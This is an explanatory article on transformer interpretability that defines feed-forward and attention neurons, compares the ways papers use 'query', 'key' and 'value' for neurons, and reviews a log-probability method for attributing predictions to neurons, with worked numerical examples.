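# Query, key and value neurons in transformers: how the roles are assigned and why they are hard to tell apart

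## What do attention and feed-forward blocks compute, and what is a neuron in them?

Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks produce their outputs, label individual units in a language model "query neurons", "key neurons" or "value neurons" according to the part each plays in a prediction. Some units push the model towards an answer directly, some activate other units that do so, and some change which earlier words the model uses. These models are transformers, the design behind GPT-2, Llama and most large language models since.

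A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It starts with a learned vector for each token in the sequence, called an embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. A stack of layers then changes these vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, followed by a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately.

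### The residual stream and the output layer

Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result back on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. At any depth it is simply a sum, which Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes for position $i$ as

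$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_c \Delta_c(i)$$

Here $\mathrm{emb}(t_i)$ is the token's embedding, $\mathrm{pos}(i)$ is a vector for its position (which GPT-2 has but many later models do not), and $\Delta_c(i)$ is what the earlier component $c$ added at that position. A component "writes" to the stream by adding to it and "reads" from it by taking dot products between the stream and the component's weights.

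In the prompt "The capital of France is", the last token's vector begins as the embedding of "is" plus a position vector, so it contains nothing about France. The first attention block can add information from the four earlier positions. The first feed-forward block then computes another vector from the updated one and adds it, and the next layer repeats both steps. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix (the output layer) takes the dot product of the final vector with one direction for each vocabulary token, which gives each token a score, called its logit.

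The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, show this with a vocabulary of four tokens whose logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives the first token a probability of 0.03. Adding 3, 1, 1 and 1 to these logits raises that probability to 0.20. Adding 6, 4, 4 and 4 instead gives the same probability, because it only adds a further 3 to every logit.

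Because the output layer is linear, the logits split in the same way as the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes them as a sum with one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original embedding. Each term is that component's direct contribution to the logits and excludes its effects through later components.

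There are also many indirect routes. What a component writes stays in the stream unless a later one cancels it, so a unit in layer 2 can affect a unit in layer 9 without layers 3 to 8 relaying its output. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. These neurons' write directions must therefore overlap, and a later component that reads one of them will usually also read a little of many others.

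### Feed-forward neurons

A feed-forward block consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function $g$ between them. One can write its output as a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_k m_k\, w_k, \qquad m_k = g(r_k \cdot x)$$

Neuron $k$ has a read vector $r_k$ and a write vector $w_k$, both with the same dimension as the stream. The dot product $r_k \cdot x$ measures how far the stream points along the read vector. The function $g$ converts this number into the activation $m_k$, and the neuron adds $m_k w_k$ to the stream. (Papers that treat the block as a key-value memory call $r_k$ a key and $w_k$ a value, but those words mean something different in attention.) Both vectors are fixed after training, so only the activation varies between prompts and tokens. GPT-2 large has 5,120 such neurons in each of its 36 layers.

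The oldest common choice for $g$ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed version that dips slightly below zero. With both functions, strong activations are always positive, and the neuron either adds its write vector or adds almost nothing.

Because $x$ is a sum, the dot product $r_k \cdot x$ is a sum too. An earlier neuron with activation $m$ and write vector $w$ contributes exactly $m\,(r_k \cdot w)$ to it, and this is how one neuron helps to activate another. After the nonlinearity, the effect of that contribution depends on the others. Under ReLU, adding 2 changes nothing if the other contributions sum to −5, but raises the output by 2 if their sum is positive.

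The nonlinearity $g$ is also the reason for treating neurons as units, as Ferrando and colleagues argue. Without $g$, one could rotate the block's internal coordinates by any rotation matrix, undo the rotation in the second weight matrix, and get the same output from an entirely different set of "neurons". Because $g$ acts on each coordinate separately, the coordinates can no longer be rotated freely, so each one is more likely to mean something. This argument does not show that any particular neuron stands for one thing.

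### Gated neurons

Most later models use a different feed-forward block. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several gated versions, in which the block computes two sets of dot products from the stream and multiplies them together. The version called SwiGLU gives each neuron the activation

$$m_k = \mathrm{Swish}(r_k^{\mathrm{gate}} \cdot x)\,(r_k^{\mathrm{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

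A neuron in a gated block has two read vectors, a gate vector and a linear input vector, and one write vector. To keep size and computation equal despite the third weight matrix, Shazeer cut the number of neurons per block by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048. Log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) on a task of filling in missing text fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement. *Prox* (2026) calls SwiGLU the most widely adopted gated variant in modern language models and lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it.

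*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that the second read vector matters for labeling neurons, because it lets a gated neuron have a strongly negative activation. Suppose the gate's dot product is 4, which Swish turns into about 3.9. If the linear input is 3, the activation is nearly 12. If it is −3, the activation is nearly −12, and the neuron subtracts the vector it added before. A slightly negative gate reverses the sign again, but weakly, since Swish never falls much below −0.28.

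The sign of the write vector therefore has no meaning by itself. Flipping the signs of both the linear input vector and the write vector leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged. A write vector that points towards "Paris" shows that the neuron can affect the "Paris" logit, but whether it raises or lowers that logit depends on the neuron's activation on the prompt.

### One attention head

An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. The block is usually described as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the outputs, so one can study each head separately.

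Each head has a query matrix $W_Q$, a key matrix $W_K$ and a value matrix $W_V$, which in GPT-2 small turn the 768 numbers of the stream into 64, and an output matrix $W_O$, which turns 64 numbers back into 768. To compute what it adds at position $i$, the head forms a query vector there, and a key vector and a value vector at each position $j$ up to and including $i$:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

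It scores each position by the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's width:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}$$

A softmax over the positions turns these scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$, which are positive and add up to 1. The head then averages the value vectors with these weights and passes the result through the output matrix:

$$\mathrm{head}(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

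In the example, suppose that at "is" some head gives "France" a score of 3 and each of the other four tokens a score of 1. "France" gets an attention weight of about 0.65, and the others share the remaining 0.35. If the score of "France" rises to 4, its weight rises to about 0.83 and the other four weights fall by about half, although their keys haven't changed. A neuron that changes one score in a head therefore changes every weight in that row.

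Value vectors play no part in the scoring, and some evidence suggests they also need less from the stream than queries and keys do. In *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer model in which the last four layers computed their value vectors from the token embedding, with no context from earlier layers. Queries and keys still came from the stream. The loss on held-out text improved slightly, from 0.854 to 0.845 bits per byte. The paper's models were small, at 135 million and 780 million parameters, and were trained this way from the start, so the result gives little evidence of how much a standard model's value vectors take from earlier neurons.

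### The two products that describe a head

The query and key matrices only ever act together. Substituting the definitions into the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

and the same step for the output gives

$$\mathrm{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The query-key product $W_{QK}$ determines where the head attends, by taking the vectors at two positions and returning one number for how well they match. The value-output product $W_{OV}$ determines what the head moves, by turning the vector at the source position into the vector that arrives at the destination. In GPT-2 small, both are 768 by 768 matrices of rank at most 64, so a head ignores most directions in the stream and can write only to a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. Both matrices are fixed once training ends,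 as Wang stresses, whereas the model computes new attention weights for every text.

The query-key and value-output products are more reliable to interpret than the four matrices that form them. Applying the same rotation to a head's queries and keys leaves every dot product between them unchanged, so a single number in a query vector, such as the seventeenth, has no meaning that survives the rotation.

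### Attention neurons

Yu and Ananiadou extend the word "neuron" to attention by splitting a head along the coordinates of its value vector. Attention neuron $k$ has the $k$-th row of $W_V$ as its read vector $r_k$ and the $k$-th column of $W_O$ as its write vector $w_k$. What it carries from position $j$ to position $i$ is

$$a_{ij}\,(r_k \cdot x_j)\, w_k$$

This looks like the feed-forward formula, except that the neuron reads at one position and writes at another, and the attention weight scales the result. The same attention neuron can therefore have a large effect on one prompt and none on the next, depending on where the head attends.

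The split lets us write the final vector entirely as a sum of neuron-sized pieces. The original Llama-7B has 32 layers, each with 11,008 feed-forward neurons and 32 attention heads of 128 coordinates. That makes 352,256 feed-forward neurons and 131,072 attention neurons. Each attention neuron adds one term for every position its head can attend to, so the sum for a ten-token prompt has about 1.66 million terms.

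The case for treating attention neurons as natural units is weaker because no nonlinear function acts on the individual coordinates between $W_V$ and $W_O$; the attention weights only mix positions. Rotating the value coordinates and undoing the rotation in $W_O$ gives the same head with a different set of attention neurons. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for values that have passed through an elementwise nonlinearity. An attention neuron may still have a clear function, but there is no architectural reason to expect one.

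### Three details of current models

Before each block, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the stream vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and applies learned weights. Llama models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction. One can fold the fixed linear part into the next weight matrix, but the divisor depends on the whole vector, so a large output from one component shrinks all the other components' contributions to the next block's input.

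Rotary position encoding, the most common scheme according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), rotates each query and key by angles that depend on its position. This makes the score depend on the distance between two tokens rather than on their absolute positions. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes that the rotation preserves the vectors' lengths. A head in such a model in effect has a separate query-key product for each distance.

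In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head. *GQA* (2023) defines this design, and *HydraHead* (2026) describes it as the predominant choice in modern models. With this design, an attention neuron has one read vector but several write vectors, one for each query head in the group.

### What a role label has to answer

*Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU* (2026) sorts the weight matrices of a SwiGLU layer by their input. The query, key and value matrices and both sets of feed-forward read vectors take the normalised residual stream as input. All of these in every later layer, as well as the output layer, can therefore read what a given feed-forward neuron wrote.

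A neuron's position narrows the choice of role a little. A neuron active at "is", the last position, can affect the prediction directly through the output layer, through later neurons at that position, or through a later head's query, key or value input. The output layer predicts the next token from the last position's vector alone, so the effect of a neuron active at "France" has to pass through a later head's key or value input at some point to reach that position. The neuron's formula, an activation times a write vector, is the same in all these cases, so a role label has to specify the later component through which the neuron affects the prediction.

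## What do "query", "key" and "value" mean when said of a neuron?

An attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream: the query, the key and the value. Researchers have applied these words to neurons in several ways, so two papers can label the same neuron differently even when they agree about what it does.

To compare the usages, take neuron 8744 in the feed-forward block of layer 7 of the original Llama-7B. Yu and Ananiadou found that the output layer gives its write vector high scores for "Belgium", "Ireland", "Vienna" and "Netherlands". They also list an attention neuron, number 70 in head 12 of layer 23, whose write vector scores highly for "German", "Greek" and "Dutch". Suppose neuron 8744 helps activate this attention neuron on some prompt.

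### Memory usage: a key and a value in every neuron

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, compared the feed-forward block with an older design called a neural memory. A neural memory matches its input against a list of stored keys, turns the matches into weights with a softmax, and returns the weighted average of the stored values. Side by side, the two are

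$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = g(x K^\top)\,V, \qquad \mathrm{Memory}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(x K^\top)\,V$$

Each row of $K$ is one neuron's read vector and each row of $V$ is one neuron's write vector. In this usage every feed-forward neuron has a key and a value, including neuron 8744. No neuron is a query, since that part falls to the stream vector $x$. (Geva and colleagues studied a model with ReLU. In a gated model like Llama, a neuron has two read vectors, so "the key" is ambiguous.)

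Unlike an attention head, a feed-forward block has no softmax, so one neuron's activation doesn't reduce another's, and hundreds can be strongly active together. Its keys and values are fixed weights, whereas a head computes new ones from every token in the prompt. The block can therefore retrieve what training put into its weights, but not information from other token positions.

Geva and colleagues tested whether people could interpret the stored keys and values. They used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and sampled 10 neurons per layer, 160 out of 65,536. For each neuron, they retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that activated it most, and asked graduate students to note any pattern that appeared in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and these patterns covered 65% to 80% of the sentence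 beginnings. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly shallow, such as ending with the word "substitutes". Topics such as television shows were more common from layer 10 onwards.

For the values, they checked whether the token to which each write vector gives the highest score was the word that followed the text that activated the neuron most. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. In the upper layers the rate rose to 3.5% of neurons, against 0.0004% for a random guess. The match was much stronger for some neurons. One in layer 15 has "part" as its top token, and "part" followed 92% of the 50 texts that activated it most, including one that ends in "owing in large".

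The evidence about keys covers only each neuron's strongest activations, with one annotator per neuron. The evidence about values is weaker, because 3.5% is far above chance but leaves out the great majority of neurons. A single neuron also rarely determines a block's output. In at least 68% of examples, the block's top token differed from the top token of any of its neurons. "Key" and "value" therefore describe a neuron's algebra exactly, but only a minority of the neurons tested fit the picture of a stored pattern with its continuation.

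### Attribution usage: query neurons and value neurons

Yu and Ananiadou apply the terms to whole neurons. They call a neuron a value neuron if its output directly raises the probability of the answer token, and a query neuron if its output helps activate value neurons, whether or not it carries any information about the answer. They list neuron 8744 as a query neuron and attention neuron 70 as a value neuron.

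The name "query neuron" makes sense as an extension of the memory usage. If a neuron's read vector is a key, then the stream vector matched against it is a query, and earlier neurons supply parts of that vector. But the paper also keeps the older sense, calling a neuron's read vector its "subkey" and its write vector its "subvalue", though it calls no neurons "key neurons". Every query neuron therefore has a subvalue, including neuron 8744, which is not a value neuron.

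These labels depend on the answer. A neuron that helps activate the value neurons for "French" may have no effect on those for "seven". A neuron can also have both labels for the same answer. Yu and Ananiadou report that attention neurons in the middle-to-late layers promote the answer themselves and also activate later neurons that promote it.

### Composition usage: which input of a later head?

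Elhage and colleagues introduced a third usage for attention heads that feed other heads. A later head takes in the stream through its query, key and value matrices, and they speak of Q-composition, K-composition or V-composition according to which matrix picks up what the earlier head wrote. Wang applies the same distinction to feed-forward neurons as writers. Leaving normalisation aside, a neuron with activation $m$ and write vector $w$ adds the following to a later head's vectors at the neuron's own position:

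$$m\,W_Q w \ \text{to the query}, \qquad m\,W_K w \ \text{to the key}, \qquad m\,W_V w \ \text{to the value}$$

A neuron is query-side for a head if it acts through that head's query, key-side if it acts through the key, and value-side if it acts through the value. Query-side and key-side neurons change where the head attends, and value-side neurons change what information it moves. The label has to name a head because the same neuron could have different roles for different heads. For example, neuron 8744 could be value-side for head 12 of layer 23 and key-side for a head in layer 15.

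Such a label may not describe how the component that writes the information works internally, as an example from Elhage and colleagues shows. Their induction heads continue a repeated sequence by finding the token that came after the current token last time. They rely on a head in the previous layer that copies information about each token to the next position. The induction head's key matrix reads this copy, so the earlier head is key-side for the induction head, even though it moved the information through its own value and output matrices.

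### Literal usage: the coordinates of a head's vectors

One could also use the words literally and call the numbers in a head's query, key and value vectors its query, key and value neurons. In Llama-7B, each of these vectors has 128 numbers. Neuron 8744 would then be none of the three, because it belongs to a feed-forward block.

Yu and Ananiadou define attention neurons by splitting the value vector, so every attention neuron, including attention neuron 70, is literally a value coordinate. When they call one of these value coordinates a query neuron, they mean that it activates something later on.

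| Usage | "Query" | "Key" | "Value" | Neuron 8744 in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (Geva and colleagues) | the stream vector entering the block | a neuron's read vector | the same neuron's write vector | has a key and a value |
| Attribution (Yu and Ananiadou) | a neuron that helps activate value neurons | only in "subkey", a read vector | a neuron that directly raises the answer's probability | a query neuron |
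| Composition (Elhage and colleagues) | feeding a later head's query input | feeding its key input | feeding its value input | value-side for head 12 of layer 23 |
| Literal | a coordinate of a head's query vector | a coordinate of its key vector | a coordinate of its value vector | none of these |

In the phrase "query-relevant neurons", "query" means a user's question, and the neurons are those relevant to answering it, so the phrase fits none of these usages.

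### Why the query neurons of an attention neuron are value-side

In the last column, the same neuron is both a query neuron and value-side because of how Yu and Ananiadou score query neurons. They take the dot product of an earlier neuron's write vector with the value neuron's read vector, and a large product means that the earlier neuron helps to activate the value neuron. If the value neuron is an attention neuron, its read vector is a row of the head's value matrix, so a high score means that the earlier neuron feeds the head's value input.

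The score leaves out the attention weight. An attention neuron adds $a_{ij}\,(r \cdot x_j)\,w$ from position $j$ to position $i$, and an earlier neuron can increase this by raising either the attention weight $a_{ij}$ or the dot product $r \cdot x_j$. Suppose the attention weight is 0.1 and the dot product is 2, so the attention neuron adds 0.2 times its write vector $w$. If one earlier neuron raises the dot product to 3, the attention neuron adds 0.3 times $w$. If another instead changes the head's query so that the attention weight rises to 0.6, it adds 1.2 times $w$. The second neuron has ten times the effect of the first, but its score as a query neuron may be zero because the score contains neither the query matrix nor the key matrix.

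So a list of query neurons in the attribution usage can miss exactly the neurons that a reader used to the composition usage would expect to find. Yu and Ananiadou report that early and middle feed-forward neurons activate the attention neurons that promote an answer, but the scores behind this finding measure what the heads move, not how the heads come to attend to the right token.

If the value neuron is a feed-forward neuron, the composition usage has no label for the link, because the query neuron acts on a feed-forward read vector at the same position and that step involves no attention head's query, key or value input.

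### Rewriting a head without changing what it does

The literal usage has a deeper problem, which also affects attention neurons in the other usages. The coordinates of a head's vectors depend on an arbitrary choice. Take any invertible matrix $M$ of the head's width, and replace the value and output matrices as follows:

$$W_V' = M W_V, \qquad W_O' = W_O M^{-1}, \qquad W_O' W_V' = W_O M^{-1} M W_V = W_O W_V$$

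*On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that transforming the two matrices with any invertible matrix, not just the rotations discussed earlier, leaves the head's output unchanged for every possible input, as long as the product of the two matrices stays the same. It concludes that only this product can be identified from what the head does.

A head of width 2 on a stream of width 2 shows what happens to the individual neurons. Let $W_V$ and $W_O$ both be the identity matrix, and choose

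$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the head attends entirely to one position, where the stream vector is $(3, 1)$.

| | Original head | Rewritten head |
|---|---|---|
| Value vector | (3, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Attention neuron 1 adds | (3, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Attention neuron 2 adds | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
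| Output of the head | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Output with neuron 2 set to zero | (3, 0) | (4, 0) |

Now suppose the first direction of the stream raises the "Paris" logit and the second has no effect on it. In the original head, neuron 2 doesn't affect the "Paris" logit. In the rewritten head, neuron 2 lowers that logit, and removing the neuron raises it by 1. Both the attribution label and the ablation result have changed, although the two heads give identical outputs on every prompt.

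Queries and keys have the same freedom. Multiplying the key matrix by $M$ and the query matrix by the transposed inverse of $M$ leaves every score unchanged. With the matrix above, a query of $(1, 2)$ and a key of $(3, 1)$ become $(1, 1)$ and $(4, 1)$. The score is still 5, but the two coordinates now contribute 4 and 1 instead of 3 and 2. The angles between keys can also change. The keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are at right angles, become $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, which are 45 degrees apart.

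*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) turns this into a general rule. If a claim about an internal vector is true for one set of weights but false for another that computes the same function, it describes the chosen weights, not what the model computes. By this rule, a claim about a head's total output can describe what the model computes, but a claim about the 70th coordinate of a value vector cannot.

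Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, only partly determines the coordinates. It favors some choices of $M$ over others, but it doesn't favor one rotation over another, because a rotation leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses this freedom to look for rotations of the value coordinates that make a model easier to store at low precision. Two copies of a model that compute the same function could therefore have different attention neurons.

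Attention neuron 70 in head 12 of layer 23 has a readable write vector, but this may reflect the head's specialty rather than anything particular to its 70th coordinate. Yu and Ananiadou also find that the head as a whole is among the most important in the model for languages, capitals and countries. If most of what a head can write concerns nationalities, many directions in its output space will look like nationalities, whichever coordinates one picks.

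### What rotary encoding leaves of this freedom

Rotary position encoding restricts the choice of $M$ for queries and keys. It groups a head's coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed as the distance between two tokens grows. A rewriting must preserve the score at every distance, so $M$ must commute with all these rotations. According to Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, $M$ can then only rotate each pair and rescale it by a positive factor. This leaves 128 free numbers in a head of width 128, compared with 16,384 for an unrestricted matrix.

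In a rotary model, the matrix $M$ of the worked example is no longer allowed, because it combines a rotation with an unequal stretch. Turning both the query and the key by 90 degrees is still allowed. The query $(1, 2)$ becomes $(-2, 1)$ and the key $(3, 1)$ becomes $(-1, 3)$, so the score is still 5, but the two coordinates swap contributions. It therefore makes sense to ask what a pair of query coordinates does, since each pair has its own rotation speed, but a single coordinate still has no meaning of its own. Yao and colleagues likewise conclude that the remaining freedom makes angles between query vectors, or between key vectors, depend on the choice of weights.

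Quantities that rewriting leaves unchanged can still be informative about a head. Bento computes, from the query-key product alone, how much a head's scores can vary with distance. Across four rotary models with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, the heads with the lowest values tended to be the induction heads (rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74), although a low value alone doesn't make a head an induction head.

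Rotary encoding acts only on queries and keys, so none of this restricts the value coordinates. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that the freedom between value and output matrices does not depend on the position encoding. In grouped-query attention, query heads that share a value head must also share its rotation, as *GaugeQuant* points out, but it can be any rotation. Attention neurons in current models are therefore about as arbitrary as those in GPT-2.

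### Why feed-forward neurons are better defined

The nonlinearity in a feed-forward block prevents this kind of rewriting. If two ReLU neurons have dot products of 3 and −1 with the stream, their activations are 3 and 0. Applying the matrix $M$ from above before the ReLU changes the dot products to 2 and −1, and the activations to 2 and 0. Applying $M^{-1}$ afterwards still gives 2 and 0, so it doesn't recover the original 3. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) finds that the elementwise function limits this kind of rewriting to permutations, which only reorder the neurons.

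In a SwiGLU block, one can double a neuron's linear input vector and halve its write vector without changing the vector it adds to the stream, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* notes. The neuron's activation still doubles. Comparing two neurons by their activations alone is therefore unsafe, and it is better to compare the activation times the write vector.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term "privileged basis" for coordinates that the architecture makes special in this way. Such a basis makes features (the properties of the input that a network represents) more likely to line up with single neurons, but often they don't.

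So in the running example, neuron 8744 stays the same under every rewriting considered here, apart from its number and scale. Attention neuron 70 doesn't, so the claim "neuron 8744 activates attention neuron 70" depends on how head 12's matrices are written down. The claim "neuron 8744 is value-side for head 12 of layer 23" doesn't depend on that choice, because a rewriting changes the coordinates of $W_V w$ but not what the head passes on, $W_O W_V w$.

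## How are neurons that promote the answer, and neurons that activate them, found?

The simplest way to find the neurons behind a prediction is to remove one neuron at a time, rerun the model and record how the answer's probability changes. Llama-7B has 352,256 feed-forward neurons, so this would take about 1.1 billion runs for the 3,141 prompts on which Yu and Ananiadou tested the model.

The method runs the model once per prompt, stores the activations and attention weights, and computes every neuron's score from these and the model's weights. It first finds the value neurons, which raise the answer's probability directly, and then the query neurons, which help to activate the value neurons.

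### Vocabulary projection and direct logit attribution

The first step builds on an older technique, vocabulary projection. Vocabulary projection takes the dot product of a neuron's write vector with each token's direction in the unembedding matrix, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. For neuron 3771 in layer 29 of GPT-2 large, these tokens include "Chile", "Nicaragua", "Finland" and "Ireland". In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist introduced a similar idea, the "logit lens", which applies the output layer to the residual stream partway through the model.

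This list is the same for every prompt, because it depends only on the weights. Direct logit attribution also uses the neuron's activation. If $u_t$ is the direction of token $t$ in the unembedding matrix, a neuron with activation $m_k$ and write vector $w_k$ adds $m_k\,(u_t \cdot w_k)$ to that token's logit.

The same works for attention. *Who is In Charge?* (2025), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, computes what one layer's heads bring to the logit from source position $j$ as

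$$c_j = \sum_h a^h_{ij}\; v^h_j \cdot \left(W_O^{h\top} u_t\right)$$

where $a^h_{ij}$ is the stored attention weight of head $h$ and $v^h_j$ is its value vector. The formula credits a position for what the heads moved from there. It gives no credit to the neurons that made the heads attend there.

The forum post *Exploring Vocabulary Alignment of Neurons in Llama-3.2-1B* reports, as an informal observation, that logit attribution often traces the generated token to a single neuron's output.

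Logit contributions can also mislead. In Yu and Ananiadou's example, four tokens have logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a neuron adds 1, 1, 1 and 3 to them. This raises the first token's logit but lowers its probability from 0.03 to 0.01, because the last token's logit rises more.

Using the change in probability instead creates another problem. *TPA* (2025), which attributes next-token probabilities to a model's components to detect hallucinations, points out that the changes from separate heads do not add up to the change from the whole attention block. This is because the softmax makes each change depend on what is already in the residual stream.

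### The score for value neurons

Yu and Ananiadou use the change in log probability as a compromise. For a neuron that adds the vector $v$ to the stream vector $x$, the score for answer token $t$ is

$$\mathrm{Imp}(v) = \log p(t \mid x + v) - \log p(t \mid x)$$

For an attention neuron, $x$ is the stream entering the attention block. For a feed-forward neuron, it is the stream after that layer's attention block has added its output. Both probabilities come from applying the unembedding matrix and the softmax at that point, as if the model stopped there. A neuron therefore gets credit for promoting the answer even if a later layer cancels its contribution.

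Suppose a neuron's write vector has scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1 for the four tokens in the example. Its effect on the first token depends on its activation:

| Activation | Added to the four logits | First token's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.20 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 6, 2, 2, 2 | 0.64 | 3.00 |
| −2 | −6, −2, −2, −2 | below 0.001 | −3.97 |

Doubling the activation less than doubles the score. The reason becomes clear if one writes out the log probabilities:

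$$\mathrm{Imp}(v) = u_t \cdot v - \log\frac{Z(x+v)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_s e^{u_s \cdot x}$$

The first term is the neuron's contribution to the answer's logit, and these contributions add up exactly over neurons. The second term subtracts the neuron's effect across all tokens. When $v$ is small, this term is close to the average amount the neuron adds to the logits, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. At an activation of 1, that average is about 1.06, which gives an approximate score of 1.94 instead of 1.81.

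The scores of several neurons therefore add up only roughly. In Llama-7B, the feed-forward layers' scores for prompts about languages total 1.74 when each layer is scored as a whole and 2.5 when its neurons are scored individually. For prompts about capitals, the two totals are 4.30 and 5.1.

Taking the logarithm also changes which layers' neurons score highest. Raising the answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 scores 2.30 on the log scale, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 scores only 0.51. In plain probability, the second increase is more than 200 times larger than the first. Answers usually become probable late in the model, so a plain probability score favors neurons in later layers.

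Yu and Ananiadou checked this by moving in 60 equal steps along a straight line from the first layer's input to the final vector. The answer's log probability rose almost linearly over the first 40 steps and more slowly after that, while its probability rose mainly over the last 20. In Llama-7B, selecting neurons by the plain probability score therefore yielded only neurons from layers 23 to 31, while the log score yielded neurons from layers 17 to 31. They acknowledge that the log score may underrate the deepest layers.

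The paper's equations also apply the unembedding matrix directly to the residual stream, without the final normalisation that GPT-2 and Llama use. Leaving it out can change the size of the scores, because normalisation rescales the stream and so makes the softmax sharper or flatter.

### Comparison with seven simpler scores

To test the score, Yu and Ananiadou took questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA whose answers were colors, months, numbers, languages, capitals or countries. They kept only prompts for which the model ranked the correct token in its top ten predictions and above every other word of its kind. This left 1,350 prompts for GPT-2 large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each prompt, they used each score to select ten feed-forward neurons, set these neurons' parameters to zero and reran the model.

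| Score used to select the ten neurons | Answer's probability, GPT-2 large | Answer's probability, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (no neurons removed) | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Log probability from the neuron's output alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Increase in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Activation times 1/rank of the answer | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| 1/rank of the answer | 5.8% | 18.1% |
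| Length of the write vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Activation times length | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |

"Rank" here means the answer's place in the neuron's vocabulary projection. Removing ten neurons out of 352,256 more than halves the answer's probability in Llama-7B, so the score finds neurons that affect the answer. But its lead over the next two scores is small, and the paper gives no error margins. Most of the gain comes from combining the activation with the write vector's effect on the answer, and taking the rest of the stream into account adds less.

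The last three scores in the table are weak baselines because they don't use the answer. Still, removing the ten most active neurons made the answer slightly *more* likely in both models. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that strongly active neurons may promote competing tokens.

The comparison includes no method based on gradients or on rerunning the model with changed activations. The authors list this among their limitations.

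### Where the value neurons are

The layers with the highest total scores are all in the second half of each model. In Llama-7B, the top ten for every kind of answer are between layers 16 and 31 (counting from 0) and include both attention and feed-forward layers. Related kinds of answer share high-scoring layers. Attention layer 23 ranks first for languages, capitals and countries, while feed-forward layer 29 ranks first for colors and feed-forward layer 31 for numbers.

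The same pattern appears for single heads, where Yu and Ananiadou tested whether the effect was specific to one kind of answer. They removed the top 1% of heads for that kind, which is 7 heads in GPT-2 large and 10 in Llama-7B. The probability of answers of that kind fell by 53.3% in GPT-2 large and 48.2% in Llama-7B, while the probability of unrelated kinds fell by only 9.5% and 8.7%.

At the level of neurons, they removed the top 200 attention neurons and the top 100 feed-forward neurons for each prompt. The answer's probability fell by 99.2% in GPT-2 large and 99.6% in Llama-7B, against 0.14% for the same number of random neurons. (The text of the paper's appendix gives 98.7% and 97.1%, but the table beside it agrees with the higher figures.)

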